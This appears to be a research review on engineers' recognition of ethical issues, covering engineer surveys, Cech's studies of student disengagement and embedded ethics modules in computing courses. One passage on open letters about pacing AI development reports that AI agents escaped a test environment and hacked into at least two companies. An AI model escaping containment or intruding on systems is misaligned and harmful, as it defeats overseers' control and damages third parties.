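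Engineers who could not change a project sometimes refused to work on it. One deliberately wrote poor software when asked to get around spam filters. Another refused to release a rushed update that might endanger patients and told a hospital manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Resigning had mixed results. One company hired a replacement, but a client cancelled another project after the engineer left. Widder and colleagues count the kinds of concern but not the outcomes, so it is unclear how often these tactics worked.

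Money strongly influenced who felt able to object. One engineer could afford to leave because of a life insurance payment after his father's death, while others mentioned families to support. Immigrants on American work visas whose jobs end may have to leave the country if they do not find another quickly. Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking, but so did friendly ones, whom people did not want to upset. Contractors felt pressure to please clients. Several people described anxiety or depression, and one was so distressed about his assignment that he vomited in the car park before work.

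### How far this counts against an interpretive deficit

This case is the strongest evidence so far against treating non-recognition as the main problem. Respondents raised their concerns without a checklist, and many had acted on them long before the survey. Some left or lost jobs as a result. A course on spotting ethical issues would have done little for them. Widder and colleagues conclude that researchers and teachers should focus less on helping engineers identify problems and more on helping them gain the power, including collective power, to solve those problems.

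However, people who had never had an ethical concern had little reason to answer, and the researchers recruited partly through online channels about software ethics. They acknowledge that the survey cannot show how common any concern is. It also cannot show what respondents missed. Someone who noticed one problem in 17 years and overlooked 20 others would have given the same answers as someone who noticed that problem and overlooked none.

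Most of the concerns were also about something an employer had openly asked for. An engineer can easily see that drone navigation might have a military use, or that an app for tracking staff affects their privacy. Unfair treatment is more often a side effect that nobody requested, like the racial differences in Gogoll's insurance prices. Engineers could be good at recognising the first sort of problem but poor at recognising the second. The flood insurance case is an exception, but that engineer had personal experience to draw on, and a colleague without it might have seen only a rounding rule.

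### Asking people who did not volunteer a concern

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader group of 217 software practitioners, whom they paid to take part through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They defined an ethical concern as anything about the software that could harm society or users, and gave respondents a list of 16 issues. About 57% said their employer's software raised ethical issues to some extent, and 41% said it raised none. Of the 181 who answered a question about their own work, 68 said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

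The respondents who reported issues seem to have been less powerless than the engineers in *It's about power*. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 27% said speaking to senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product. But of the 22 people whose employers put deadlines first when developing features, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations.

Olson and colleagues also report that women, people of colour and disabled people raised ethical concerns more often, and that women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that their employers valued their opinions. These differences could come from gender, race or national working culture. The survey cannot separate these factors because its two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, mainly South Africa, and it included only seven white women. Olson and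 colleagues suggest that a South African tradition of communal responsibility may have contributed, but they did not test this.

Some of the 41% who reported no issues may have worked on harmless software, while others may have overlooked a problem or thought it unimportant. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes another survey, by researchers in Oslo, in which more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that ethical concerns extend beyond a few activists. But people can regret a project after its effects become obvious, so the figure does not show what they recognised while they could still have changed the project.

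### Which concerns come to mind

The concerns engineers report depend partly on how they are asked. Olson and colleagues took their list from complaints in app reviews, and it did not include military uses, the most common concern in the open survey. When respondents described issues in their own words, 42 of the 164 classified comments were about privacy, 19 were about accessibility, and at most five were about discrimination, although discrimination was on the list.

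Publicity seems to make some concerns easier to recognise. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that they recognised narrow kinds of bias and privacy problems more readily than other harms. They attribute this to well-known face recognition scandals and European privacy law, which gave engineers a shared vocabulary. One participant, who did AI research for the military, was interested in measurable bias inside weapons but less concerned about bias in whom his customers chose to aim them at. Widder similarly found that ethical work gained some legitimacy when it relied on numbers and automation.

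This appears to conflict with the two surveys, in which people rarely mentioned discrimination or inequality. One possible reason is that engineers think of bias when asked about responsible AI, as in Widder and Nafus's study, but not when asked what has troubled them at work. If so, they know about bias but do not connect it with their own software, which is the narrower form of Gogoll's claim.

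Physical danger may also be easier to recognise than unfairness. According to *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm to people. A developer of health-care AI felt personally responsible for users' well-being, while others tended to think about contracts, customers and the law.

In July 2026, AI company employees raised other concerns in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the letter asked for the ability to slow down if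 necessary, not for a pause. The signatories feared that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories had reason to think about this, because OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees signed another letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI.

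The letters are weak evidence that engineers recognise dramatic dangers more readily than unfair treatment, because signing one shows agreement with a concern somebody else has already put into words. People who signed may care just as much about fairness. Signing also carried less risk than objecting alone to a manager, since Anthropic's chief executive signed "Pacing the Frontier" too. Even so, a copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 267 anonymous signatures.

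The letter shows that junior staff are not the only people who lack power. If its signatories are right about competition, even a chief executive who recognises the danger cannot remove it alone.

### Somebody else's module

Most of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought preventing it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. An AI product may combine a university's research, a free software library and a model that another company trained, before a fourth organisation installs it for a customer.

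People at every stage thought someone else was responsible. One participant, whose work was far removed from any finished product, compared it to making equipment that makes pipes, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built demonstrations of translation software knew that translations could be biased, but thought that correcting them was the responsibility of the client who would eventually offer the service to the public. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that other staff dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

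This fits the third of the six explanations, in which an engineer sees an issue but assigns it to another role. The participants could usually describe the harm, and some felt strongly about it outside work. One found it hard to answer when people asked whether AI work meant helping drones kill people.

Dividing the work can also keep engineers from recognising a problem. One client asked a team for "object tracking". An engineer who watched the client's videos saw garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that the software would record them as doing nothing whenever they took a break. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team to look at the videos. Her colleagues could have worked on the project for months and seen only a problem in computer vision. None of them was keen on the project, and the team kept giving it low priority until the client lost interest.

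### The case for dividing responsibility

Passing a question to someone else is often reasonable. Engineers are experts in software, and nobody elected them to decide whether a country should use military drones or how much lenders may charge. They are also an unrepresentative group. Of the 27 people Widder and Nafus interviewed, 26 were men. Giving engineers more power would help them act on bad judgments as well as good ones. People who dislike spam may admire the engineer who sabotaged the software for getting around spam filters, but an engineer who disapproved of contraception could do the same to a pharmacy's ordering system.

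*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) divides these decisions more precisely, using the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. Society decides through politics and law whether such robots are acceptable. A company's management decides whether to build one and how to make money from it, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. The developers then decide how to implement each feature. If the robot uses video, for instance, they may be able to design it never to store the footage.

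In this scheme, developers should concentrate on the choices they control. They do not have to settle whether robots should replace human carers. But a developer who thinks that the people above them have overlooked a serious issue has a duty to check whether they have. By contrast, the translation engineer assumed that the client would know about bias and apparently did not ask.

Griffin, whose research features in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, argues that it suits companies to treat developers as "code monkeys" who do not ask questions that might reduce profits. In 2022, Griffin and colleagues interviewed 40 AI developers and asked whether developers could pause a project or withdraw part of it to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. Sixteen thought developers should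 have the authority to do this themselves, while 18 thought they should only be able to refer the matter upwards.

These people were willing to discuss ethics with a researcher, and they described what they could do, which may differ from what would happen if they tried. Still, their answers suggest that some developers who leave a decision to a manager do so out of principle, not because they are afraid or missed the problem.

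### Choices that exist only in the code

The main objection to this division is that some ethical choices never reach the people who are supposed to make them. Management may decide that an app should be fast, and a legislature may decide that companies must delete data on request, but it is a developer who decides to keep a cache for 72 hours, perhaps by accepting a default setting, and nobody else may know about it.

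Gogoll and colleagues agree that developers have some freedom of this kind, because their instructions are never complete. They add that management has little control over the details once development begins. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much those details matter. Storing video or choosing how to round a coordinate may sound minor compared with deciding to build a robot, but so might choosing to predict cost in the health-care risk score.

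Griffin's interviews support this objection. Developers described choosing which data to keep, what goal to give a model and how to balance safety against fairness, often on their own. Some realised that these were ethical decisions, but Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers often do not realise how many they make. *Excuses, excuses* draws on the same kind of research to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their official role, but lack a community to examine their choices with.

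Dividing responsibility also works only if someone accepts each part of it. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability weakens when several teams and levels of management share it, until no one has to answer for the result. Widder and Nafus suggest that companies could pass documentation along with a model, each adding what it knows about the model's flaws. The translation engineer could then warn the client about bias instead of assuming the client already knew. A client could also ask for this information before buying, as companies already do with physical goods.

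The flood insurance engineer found a choice in the code, explained its effect and offered an alternative, and the client made the decision, much as Gogoll and colleagues would recommend. Better communication would not have helped, because the people who might lose their homes in a flood had no part in the discussion and the client did not share their risk. The homeowners needed somebody with authority over the client, such as an insurance regulator, and an engineer who could report the rounding rule without losing his job.

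## Four American colleges: whether an engineering degree reduces concern for the public

The engineer who objected to rounding the coordinates of houses had once lost belongings in a flood. Most engineers have no such experience to alert them to a problem, but nearly all have studied engineering, which could in principle teach them what to look for. The sociologist Erin Cech examined whether students become more concerned about the public during their degree, and her results suggested that they become less concerned.

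Cech followed students who started engineering degrees in 2003 at four colleges in Massachusetts: MIT, the public University of Massachusetts at Amherst, the women's college Smith, and Olin, which teaches only engineering. The students answered online surveys every year. Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010) reports on 245 who stayed in engineering for all four years. A later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covers 326 students, more than half of them at MIT, with data up to 18 months after graduation.

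Students rated how important three things were to a successful career, from 1 to 5, and how important four aims were to them personally, from 1 to 4. These are the averages from the 2010 paper. The later figures are from the third year for the career questions and the fourth year for the personal ones.

| What students rated | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career: professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
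| Career: understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Career: understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Personal: improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Personal: being active in my community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| Personal: helping promote racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Personal: helping others who are in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

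All seven ratings fell, but by very different amounts. In their third year, students still rated ethical responsibilities above 4 out of 5, but they had become much less convinced that an engineer needs to understand how people use machines. That decline may matter more for recognising ethical issues, because the developer with the 72-hour cache would have had to consider what users expect before seeing a privacy problem.

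Cech averaged the four personal ratings into a score for "social consciousness", which fell from 2.90 to 2.72. The score would fall by this much if about 18% of students lowered every answer by one point and the rest kept their answers the same. According to UNC Charlotte's summary, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, concern for public welfare did not recover among students who took engineering jobs.

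The students also rated how much their degree programmes emphasised various subjects, from 1 to 4. In the first year, they gave maths and science 3.73, compared with an average of 2.94 across ethical and social issues, policy, and broad education in the humanities and social sciences. Students who saw more emphasis on ethical and social issues at the start tended to be more concerned about the public later. In Cech's slides on *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, each extra point of emphasis was associated with later ratings 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on all four measures in the article. Emphasis on policy or general education was associated with some of these measures but not others.

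### Three pillars of disengagement

Cech calls this pattern a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers treat the public's welfare as marginal to "real" engineering. She thinks it rests on three beliefs, or pillars.

Depoliticization is the belief that social and cultural concerns are irrelevant to engineering and that engineers should set them aside. Technical/social dualism, which Cech takes from Faulkner, separates technical from social work and ranks the technical higher, so a student may accept that a project has a social side and still think it matters less than the calculations. Meritocratic ideology is the belief that people succeed through talent, training and motivation and fail for lack of them, and that existing social arrangements are therefore basically fair.

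Meritocratic ideology could affect how engineers interpret data. In the hiring example, an engineer who believes that managers generally recognise talent has no particular reason to ask why the managers labelled so few people in group B as qualified.

Cech encountered something like the other two pillars as a student. In *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), she tells the University of Michigan College of Engineering that she chose electrical engineering partly because her grandmother was blind and she was interested in technology for disabled people. When she raised questions about access and fairness in her circuits and electronics classes, her classmates and professors found them strange. She eventually moved to sociology to study those questions.

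eCampus News (2014) reports that Cech's concern was that students know about public welfare problems but consider them irrelevant when they design something. Some students told the magazine that their own experience had been different. Cech's concern is close to the narrower version of Gogoll's claim, in which engineers have the concept but do not connect it with the technical decision in front of them. It could equally describe engineers who see the connection but think the problem is somebody else's responsibility.

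The surveys recorded what students cared about and how they saw their programmes, but the seven ratings do not show whether students held any of the three beliefs. The pillars are therefore Cech's interpretation of the decline, which could have other causes.

### Other explanations for the decline

Cech studied only engineering students, so it is hard to say how much studying engineering contributed to the change. Perhaps students of history or biology also became less idealistic between 2003 and 2007. Earlier research found that engineering students were less committed to social action than other students, but that could be because people who care less about social action are more likely to choose engineering.

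The 2010 paper also left out everyone who had switched to another subject. Leaving them out cannot explain the decline, because the figures compare the same people at different times. However, the paper shows nothing about students who found engineering too narrow and left. Cech suggests that students who resist the culture may eventually leave the profession.

New students rated the three career items between 4.28 and 4.39 out of 5, so the ratings had much more room to fall than to rise. Students who know almost nothing about engineering jobs may call everything important and become more selective after a few years. For instance, a student who has specialised in chemical engineering might reasonably decide that understanding how people use machines is not central to the job.

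It is also unclear what a lower career rating means. Students were judging what makes a career successful, and a student who has seen companies promote people for meeting deadlines might lower the rating without caring any less about the public. Students may also be too pessimistic about their profession. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, reports that those most worried about doing military work severely underestimated how many others were strongly concerned. Most respondents found ways to justify their own compromises, so they gave their classmates little sign of their concerns. One student who helped with the research asked not to be thanked by name, fearing it would damage their career.

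Cech describes the lack of emphasis on ethics as "causally related" to the decline. This is a strong claim for a study in which the same students described both their programmes and their own beliefs. Students who already care about ethics may choose classes that cover it, or pay more attention when a lecturer brings it up. The 2014 results suggest something of the kind, because an emphasis on writing skills was as strongly associated with later concern about the consequences of technology as an emphasis on ethics was. Writing classes might make students think about consequences, but students who value such classes may already have had broader interests.

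The comparison between colleges also fits poorly with Cech's explanation. Olin and Smith had new programmes that explicitly tried to teach ethical engagement, and students at some colleges thought their programme emphasised it more strongly than students at others did. Yet students' concern for public welfare varied little between colleges. Cech attributes this to the need for even unusual programmes to resemble the others to gain accreditation and respect. That may be true, but if a programme's emphasis had a large effect on students, we would expect their concern to differ somewhat between colleges.

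Even if the relationship is causal, it seems to be weak. Emphasis on ethics, together with gender and college, explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students' social consciousness changed. Each additional point of emphasis was associated with a change 0.22 points more favourable. If we take that figure at face value, a programme would have to raise its emphasis by about 0.8 points to cancel the average decline of 0.18, which would require students to see ethics, policy and the humanities as about as important to their degree as maths and science.

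A decline in concern for the public would also differ from a decline in the ability to recognise ethical problems. Gioia had strong convictions about corporate responsibility but did not see an ethical issue in a file of photographs of a burnt car. A student with no interest in community work might still notice immediately that a set of face photographs contains hardly any dark-skinned people. Concern presumably gives people a reason to look for problems, but Cech's surveys did not test what students noticed.

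### Four universities with a different result

Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, tried to repeat part of Cech's study at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines. They surveyed students in the autumn of 2015, in 2017, and early in 2019, shortly before most of them graduated. Their questions included four personal aims almost identical to Cech's. In Cech's 2014 article, the average for these aims fell from 2.94 to 2.74. Among the 278 students whom Howland and colleagues could compare, it fell from 2.97 to 2.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

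Chance alone probably does not explain the difference between the two studies. The gap between the two changes is more than twice its standard error, even on the cautious assumption that a student's first and second answers are uncorrelated.

The studies' timing may partly explain why their results differ. Howland and colleagues point out that their study ran through the 2016 presidential election and an intense national discussion of race. In their data, promoting racial understanding became more important to students. In Cech's 2010 data, the same aim fell more than any other personal rating and accounted for over two-fifths of the drop in the social consciousness score. A single question that is sensitive to the news could therefore explain much of the disagreement. The universities also differed, and one group of students from each period is not enough to separate the effect of the university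 from that of the period.

Students' average score on an eight-question test of professional ethics also rose slightly, from 5.6 to 5.9. They became more likely to reject the ideas that an engineer's first duty is to an employer and that users are completely responsible for risky uses of new technology. Their scores on a scale of moral disengagement, which measures how readily people excuse unethical behaviour, did not change.

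But students also ranked seven considerations in engineering work, and in all three surveys they put health and safety first and social considerations last. Ethics came third, after technical considerations. Howland and colleagues point out that "social" may have been too vague for students to understand. Still, the ranking fits other evidence that engineers recognise physical danger more readily than unfair treatment. Technical/social dualism could also lead a student to this ranking without any decline in concern.

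Only 226 of the original 757 students answered all three surveys. Their answers to the first survey were similar to those of the other students, so it does not seem that only the most concerned students kept responding. However, everyone had volunteered for a survey about ethics, and this study had no comparison group of students in other subjects either.

Howland and colleagues also did not repeat Cech's three career questions, which had shown the largest declines in Cech's study. Their study casts doubt on the claim that engineering degrees generally make students care less about society, but students may still come to think that understanding users and consequences is a smaller part of the job.

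### Other evidence about students and their teachers

Earlier studies do not settle the question. Martin, Conlon and Bowe's *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education* (2021) lists several that found a decline in students' moral reasoning or concern for the public, including work by Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney. One found a decline even after ethics training. Howland and colleagues describe research by Harding and others in which 450 students took the same survey twice, two years apart. The students' ethical reasoning improved and they did more volunteering, but their knowledge of engineering ethics barely changed and they became more likely to cheat. These are different measures, and students can evidently improve on one while getting worse on another.

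Canney and Bielefeldt also compared branches of engineering at five institutions. Environmental engineering students felt more social responsibility than civil engineering students, who felt more than mechanical engineering students. The differences were largest among first-years, who had spent little time in their programmes. This suggests that students with different values choose different branches, so the values of older students may not be a result of their education.

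*Defining a Successful Engineering Career*, by Frye and Streiner (2026), reused Cech's three career questions with 1,675 first-year students in the United States, China and the Netherlands. Students who had encountered ethics as part of another class gave higher ratings on all three, but those who had taken a general ethics or philosophy course did not. Frye and Streiner conclude that including ethics in other classes is the most effective way to teach it, but they surveyed each student only once. American students gave the highest ratings, so nationality could explain part of the difference if they had also encountered ethics in more of their classes. Because all the students were in their first year, the survey cannot show whether concern declines later.

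Engineering lecturers may also influence what students count as an ethical reason. Freeborn, Sweeney and Major (2026), in *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*, gave 38 lecturers at the University of Alabama a test with six dilemmas, such as what to do about industrial lubricant leaking into groundwater. For each dilemma, the lecturers picked the four most important considerations from a list. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how much weight they gave to universal principles of justice rather than to laws, conventions or their own interests.

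Lecturers who taught ethics averaged 0.42 and those who did not averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups of engineering students in earlier studies had averaged between 0.46 and 0.57. When the lecturers described teaching ethics, they mostly talked about contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that this emphasis might contribute to the disengagement Cech observed.

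If students learn that ethics means obeying the rules, they might well overlook an ethical problem with a cache or a census variable that breaks no rules. But this was a small group of lecturers at one university, and nobody tested their students. A lecturer who gives most weight to the law on groundwater pollution may be just as concerned about the people who drink the water.

### Practising engineers who remember being trained

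Cech and Cynthia Finelli, a professor of electrical engineering, later surveyed a representative sample of more than 500 working engineers in the United States. Their paper on the survey, *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), concerns training in public welfare responsibility, the duty of engineers to protect the safety and well-being of the people their work affects.

Engineers who remembered such training were 30% more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action, according to Goldenkoff and Cech's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* These increases are relative. For example, if 20% of the others had noticed an issue, 26% of those who remembered training would have, and most engineers in both groups would have noticed none.

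If both figures cover all the engineers, and people act only on issues they have noticed, then the probability of acting is the probability of noticing multiplied by the probability of acting after noticing. Trained engineers were 1.52 times as likely to act and 1.30 times as likely to notice, so those who had noticed an issue were about 1.17 times as likely to act on it as untrained engineers who had noticed one (1.52 ÷ 1.30). On these assumptions, more of the difference in action came from noticing issues than from being readier to respond to them. This would fit the idea that many engineers lack a concept or a cue.

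Cech and Finelli also found that engineers who had received public welfare training in engineering classes understood their responsibilities better and were more likely to notice issues and act on them. Training elsewhere in college, at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. Cech told the University of Michigan College of Engineering that students learn early which classes matter, so including public welfare in those classes shows them that it matters too. Employers, by contrast, have reasons not to offer training that would lead staff to question their work, and many engineers never join a professional society.

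About a third of the engineers had received this training in their undergraduate engineering programmes, and nearly a third had never received it anywhere. If both figures are right, roughly another third had received it only at work, in a professional society or elsewhere in college. More than a quarter had faced an ethical situation at work that concerned them, and 17% had faced one serious enough to make them think about leaving.

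### Why remembered training is weak evidence of cause

These findings rely on what engineers remembered, sometimes decades after graduating. An engineer who has had to report a safety problem may remember a lecture about whistleblowing that a classmate has forgotten. In the survey, the first would appear to be trained and to have noticed an issue, and the second to be untrained and to have noticed none, although both attended the lecture. The first engineer would remember the training because of what happened later at work.

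Students already interested in ethics may also have chosen courses that covered it, and they would probably have noticed more issues at work than other graduates even without those courses. Ethics requirements differ between branches of engineering too. ASME's *How to Become an Ethical Engineer* describes an Auburn University student who complained that aerospace engineers did not have to take a separate ethics course. The head of department replied that their other classes already covered the subject. If branches that teach more ethics also lead to jobs with more visible dangers, their graduates will report more issues whether or not the teaching worked.

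Reports of noticing issues also do not show how good someone is at recognising them. An engineer who noticed nothing may work for an employer that behaves well, or may have overlooked a serious problem. A trained engineer might also use the word "ethical" for a problem that an untrained colleague noticed and dealt with as a design fault, as Barocas and boyd would expect.

If an experience at work simply reminded engineers of their training, it should remind them of recent workplace courses as much as of old university lectures. Workplace training showed a much weaker link, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Differences in who gets the training are harder to rule out. Employers often send everyone on the same course, whereas students have some choice of classes and colleges, so interested students seeking out the training could also produce a link with classes alone.

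Cech and Finelli knew about the problem with memory. In a pilot study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), they and their colleagues asked 120 engineers to imagine a dilemma rather than recall one. In it, the engineers were working on a phone camera and discovered that their boss was falsifying reports. The researchers randomly varied what the false reports concealed: toxic materials, poor performance on some skin tones, a failure to meet disability requirements, or sexual harassment in the team.

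The engineers then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the issue was irrelevant to their work, and the average was 2.9. Those who remembered training in ethical responsibilities scored one point lower than the others, after allowing for differences such as education and years since graduation, but they were not noticeably more comfortable about reporting the boss. Other kinds of public welfare training had a similar link with seeing the issue as relevant, and a weaker, less certain link with feeling comfortable about reporting.

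The engineers considered the skin-tone problem about as relevant to their work as the toxic materials, but were more likely to dismiss the harassment as irrelevant. They seem to have treated problems with the product, including unequal performance, as technical and other problems as social. This is some evidence against the idea that engineers automatically class fairness as social. But only about 30 people saw each version, and every version involved a boss who was lying, which most people would recognise as wrong whatever the lie was about.

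For the same reason, the pilot did not test whether engineers would have noticed the skin-tone problem unprompted. It also could not establish cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the dilemmas but not the training. A stronger study would randomly assign students to classes with or without ethics training, then give them a design with an unmentioned flaw and see who found it.

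## Ethics taught inside technical courses and engineering teams

Some universities now teach ethics inside technical classes, the kind of training that Cech and Finelli's survey linked most clearly with noticing ethical issues at work. They add short ethics sessions, usually called modules, to courses on programming, databases or machine learning.

The argument for teaching ethics in modules within technical courses is that a separate ethics course may reinforce the technical/social dualism it is meant to correct. Students who learn to build a hiring model in one course and discuss discrimination in another may conclude that discrimination is a different subject, and perhaps somebody else's job. A module avoids this separation. It might also help students remember the ethical concern when it is relevant, since someone who learned about proxies for race while learning to choose a model's inputs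 may remember them the next time they choose inputs.

Many computer science students get no ethics teaching, either in a separate course or within technical courses. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a review in which 33% of 250 computer science programmes required a separate ethics course. Another review found that 55% of 100 American programmes required ethics teaching in either form.

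### A module on unfair hiring

The best-known programme of this kind began at Harvard in 2017. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes how it grew out of two optional courses that combined computer science with ethics. Each course had 140 to 150 applicants for 24 to 36 places. Yet even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it once they were given a technical design task.

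This is only an informal observation by their teachers, but it fits the narrower version of Gogoll's claim well. The students knew the relevant concepts and had competed for the chance to study them, so ignorance and indifference are unlikely explanations. They seem to have needed a cue to use the concepts while they were designing something.

Harvard placed philosophers, mostly doctoral students at first, in 14 computer science courses over three semesters. Each philosopher worked with the lecturer to find an ethical issue in the course material, taught one or two classes on it and set an assignment.

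In the machine-learning course, the philosopher began with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. Students then discussed an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business purpose, but its results correlated with race, partly because of past injustice. On one theory, discrimination means treating people differently because of their group, so a procedure that ignores race may be acceptable. On another, it means keeping a disadvantaged group at a disadvantage, so the same procedure may be wrong. The class used this distinction to discuss the dispute over courtroom risk scores and the mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness. For the assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm to reduce unequal results between groups and benefit the labour market, then defended their choices.

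The assignment requires students to include an ethical reason in their answer to a technical problem, which a separate ethics course can rarely do. But the philosopher had already told the students that hiring could be unfair, so they practised judging and arguing about the problem more than noticing it. The programme aims to teach all three skills.

Another module came closer to creating a cue. The 2019 version of *Embedded EthiCS* describes a programming languages course in which students were learning to verify that a program meets its specification, the list of things it must do. The philosopher introduced ethical specifications, which require the program to behave in a morally acceptable way. A developer who had learned this might specify that an app must erase deleted data within an hour. The ordinary checks would then flag a 72-hour cache as a fault even if nobody was thinking about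 privacy at the time, although someone would still have to think of the requirement first.

### What students said afterwards

Harvard students filled in a short survey after each module. In all ten surveys that Grosz and colleagues report, at least 80% of respondents found the session interesting. The proportion who said it had helped them think more clearly about the issue ranged from 60% to 100%. The lowest figure came from the introductory AI course, where only five students may have replied, since every percentage is a multiple of 20.

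These surveys measured satisfaction, had no comparison group, and did not test whether students could find an ethical problem. They also called the session an "ethics guest lecture", which does not fit the aim of showing that ethics belongs in the course. If students see a philosopher visit only once, the module could do as much as a separate ethics course to reinforce the idea that ethics is not part of technical work.

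Grosz and colleagues advise lecturers to help design the module, attend it, mention ethics at other times and make the assignment count towards the grade. But Dougherty cites a review of student attitudes which found that students who see no value in an ethics session but are graded on it tend to write whatever earns marks.

Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran a stronger evaluation in early 2021. They added two ethics modules to a second-level programming course and compared its students with those on another second-level course without them. Somerset's notes on the resulting paper give the main figures.

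The modules dealt with apps that trace the contacts of people infected with Covid-19. Such apps may protect public health at the expense of privacy. Students had to argue for an assigned viewpoint, such as that of health professionals or of people who put privacy first, and wrote a short piece worth 1% of their grade. Majedi, McClure and Wald write in *Contact Tracing* that the modules are meant to prepare students to recognise ethical issues and consider them when designing software.

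At the start and end of the study, students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The maximum score was 42.

| | With modules (217 students) | Without modules (624 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| Average score after | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Change | +4.25 | +0.34 |

Students who took the modules gained 3.91 points more than the others, which is about two-thirds of a point per question, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Educational researchers would usually call this a medium-sized effect. Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the courses at random, and the groups differed in some ways. For example, 24% of those who took the modules were women, compared with 38% of the others. But the two groups started with almost the same scores, so the modules probably caused much of the difference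 in what students reported.

It is less clear whether the students became better at noticing ethical issues. Someone can be confident about identifying them and still miss most of them. A good module might even lower students' confidence by showing them how much they had overlooked. Students also knew what the modules were for and may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Somerset suggests that future studies test whether students can identify ethical issues in specific scenarios.

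### Several modules and a gap between semesters

Harvard's programme includes ethics modules in many courses. Grosz and colleagues expected this repetition to have a "compounding effect" and eventually make ethical thinking a habit, but they described this as a hypothesis and had not yet measured the effect.

Horton and colleagues tested part of the idea in 2023. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, students again benefited from a first module, but several modules in one semester did not make them any more confident than one did. Scores fell between semesters, and modules in the next semester restored them to their earlier level. In the abstract on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, Horton and colleagues conclude that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, may be enough to maintain positive attitudes.

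These results do not look much like a compounding effect. A habit should survive a break between semesters, while the effect of a reminder fades until the next one renews it. If modules work mainly as reminders, graduates will need something similar at work, such as the regular pauses that Gogoll recommends. But interest and confidence are not habits, so students might feel less enthusiastic after a few months and still remember to ask where their data came from.

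A third Toronto study, published by Horton and colleagues in 2024, examined whether students who had taken ethics modules learned more about ethics on their own, whether they were better able to recognise ethical issues on work placements, and whether they thought the modules had helped them there. The results suggested that modules could have these effects, though the researchers said the questions needed further study. Of the Toronto studies, this one came closest to measuring whether students notice ethical issues, but a student's chance of finding one on a placement also depends on the employer.

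*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from a programme at Northeastern University, but acknowledges that such modules had become popular faster than evidence for them had accumulated.

### An index of critical reflection

Most universities evaluate their own modules with their own questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025) therefore presents a general survey. It draws on the educator Paulo Freire's idea that people first learn to analyse injustice, then come to believe they can change it, and then act. "Critical reflection" means thinking about the social effects of computing, including who holds power, and "critical agency" means believing that one can do something about those effects.

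Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tested the survey on two samples, recruited online through Prolific, of 474 and 464 people in the United States who had studied computing. In the second sample, 62% had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism. The table compares those who had with those who had not, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were still students. The last column converts each coefficient into approximate points on the survey's 1-to-6 scale.

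| What the survey measured | Example of a statement | Standardised coefficient | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in dealing with ethical issues | I could voice my views on ethics in a project | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| Belief that workplaces respond to concerns | Employers act when staff raise ethical concerns | 0.27 | 0.6 |
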